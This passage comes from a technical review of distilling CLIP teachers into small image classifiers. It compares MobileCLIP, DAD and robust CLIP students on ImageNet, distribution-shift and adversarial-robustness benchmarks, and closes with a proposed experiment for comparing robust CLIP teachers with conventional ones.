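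Some students in MobileCLIP, a family of CLIP-style models for phones, have counterparts trained on the same images without a teacher, which allows a different check. The students' training images come with stored outputs from two larger CLIP teachers and extra captions written by another model. Faghri and colleagues compare several ViT-B/16 models that each processed 13 billion image-caption pairs during training, counting repeats. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are filtered collections of web images. The last column averages results on six shifted versions of ImageNet.

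| Training data | Teachers and extra captions | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | no | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| DataComp-1B | no | 73.5 | 60.8 |
| DataComp-1B | yes | 76.8 | 65.6 |
| DFN-2B | no | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| DFN-2B | yes | 79.4 | 66.4 |

Replacing OpenAI's data with DFN-2B raises accuracy under distribution shift by 6.4 points, and adding the teachers and captions raises it by another 4.1 points. The two teachers had also trained on DFN-2B, so the second gain can't come from images that only the teachers had seen. This gain is smaller for a larger student, at only 1.4 points for a ViT-L/14, which is the same size as its teachers.

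A smaller experiment separates the effect of the teachers from that of the captions, though only for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Trained on 12.8 million images from the DFN collection, a student reached 49.9% with neither, 54.9% with the captions, 59.5% with the teachers and 63.0% with both. The runs with teachers also used stronger image augmentation, but this is unlikely to explain their higher accuracy, because stronger augmentation without teachers lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 51.1%.

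In the same experiment, better data mattered less once the student had a teacher. DFN images gave 5.3 points more than DataComp images without teachers or extra captions, but only 1.4 points more with both. This fits the Proteus result. A teacher and a good dataset seem to supply much of the same information, so a student that has one gains less from the other.

The best scores for small models come from using both. *MobileCLIP* (2023), which describes the first version of these models, reports results for individual test sets. The next table compares two of its models with the ResNet-50 models of Zhou and colleagues. The parameter counts cover only the image encoders.

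| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 26 million | 76.1 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, DAD with CLIP | 26 million | 75.7 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 7.7 |
| MobileCLIP-S0 | 11 million | 67.8 | 78.6 | 55.5 | 26.5 |
| MobileCLIP-S2 | 36 million | 74.4 | 87.0 | 62.2 | 49.3 |

MobileCLIP-S0 has less than half the parameters of the DAD student and scores 27 points higher on ImageNet-R, but eight points lower on ordinary ImageNet. MobileCLIP-S2 comes within a point of the 87.7% that Zhou and colleagues report for CLIP ViT-L/14. No S0 or S2 was trained without teachers, so the teachers' exact contribution is unknown. For the ViT-B/16 models, teachers and captions together added four to five points under distribution shift. If the smaller models gained a similar amount, most of their lead over the DAD student comes from web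 data.

The choice of test sets also affects this comparison. The six-set average includes ImageNet-O, which was designed to test whether a model detects unfamiliar objects. The small S0 scores 53.8% on it, while the ViT-B-sized MobileCLIP-B scores 41.4%. S0 trails MobileCLIP-B by about 10 points on the six-set average, and by 15 points when ImageNet-O is excluded.

A larger foundation model is not always a better teacher. When Faghri and colleagues tuned the scaling factor for each teacher, students reached 65.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a ViT-L/14 teacher and 64.0% with a larger ViT-H/14.

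### Adversarial robustness has no direct comparison

No published study seems to have trained the same small student with both a robust CLIP teacher and a conventional robust teacher. Dong and colleagues used only a robust CLIP teacher, and Lee and Chung used only conventional teachers.

One shortcut is to compare robust CLIP students with the ImageNet models on RobustBench, which ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. Several of those ImageNet models are fairly small. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) charts models with roughly 20 to 110 million parameters, including ViT-S, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50. Its robust-accuracy axis runs from 28% to 56%.

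The table shows why such a comparison provides little evidence about teachers. It compares MOO-AD's main student with an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 that Reznik and colleagues obtained elsewhere and tested at RobustBench's radius.

| | MOO-AD student | Conventional robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
| Starting point and training | CLIP's weights, then 10 epochs | 300 epochs with strong augmentation |
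| Target | soft labels from a robust CLIP | ImageNet labels |
| Classifier | text vectors for any list of classes | the 1,000 ImageNet classes |
| Test radius | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet accuracy under attack | 35.7 | 49.7 |

The conventional model was tested at the larger radius, so it should keep at least 49.7% accuracy at the smaller one. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet is therefore at least 14 points higher than the CLIP student's, a gap too large for small differences between attacks to explain.

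But the conventional model had no teacher, so its lead isn't evidence that conventional teachers are better. It trained for much longer, used the correct labels and processes four times as many patches per image. Unlike the CLIP student, it can't take on new classes.

In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the best robust CLIP ViT-L/14 kept 62.3% accuracy on ImageNet under perturbations of 2/255. The conventional Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested kept the same accuracy under perturbations twice as large (4/255), with about two-thirds as many parameters as the CLIP image encoder. More robust conventional teachers are therefore already available for a student that only has to classify ImageNet images.

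A more robust teacher may not produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung found that overconfident teachers can fail even when selected for being more robust than the student could become through ordinary adversarial training. CLIP could therefore be a better teacher than a conventionally trained model that is more robust.

A direct comparison on ImageNet would be fairly easy to design, since both kinds of teacher can supply soft labels for its 1,000 classes. Researchers could fine-tune CLIP at 4/255, the radius used to train the conventional models, and then distil each teacher into the same ViT-S or ResNet-50. Testing the students on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as well would show whether CLIP's broader pretraining makes its students more robust to natural shift than those of the conventional teachers.

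Comparing one teacher of each kind would not be enough to show which kind produces more robust students. Students distilled with RSLAD from Lee and Chung's 15 conventional teachers had robust accuracies from 41.1% to 52.2%. A CLIP teacher's student with a robust accuracy of 48% in that experiment would have beaten seven of those students and lost to eight, so the result of a one-to-one comparison would have depended on which conventional teacher the researchers chose.
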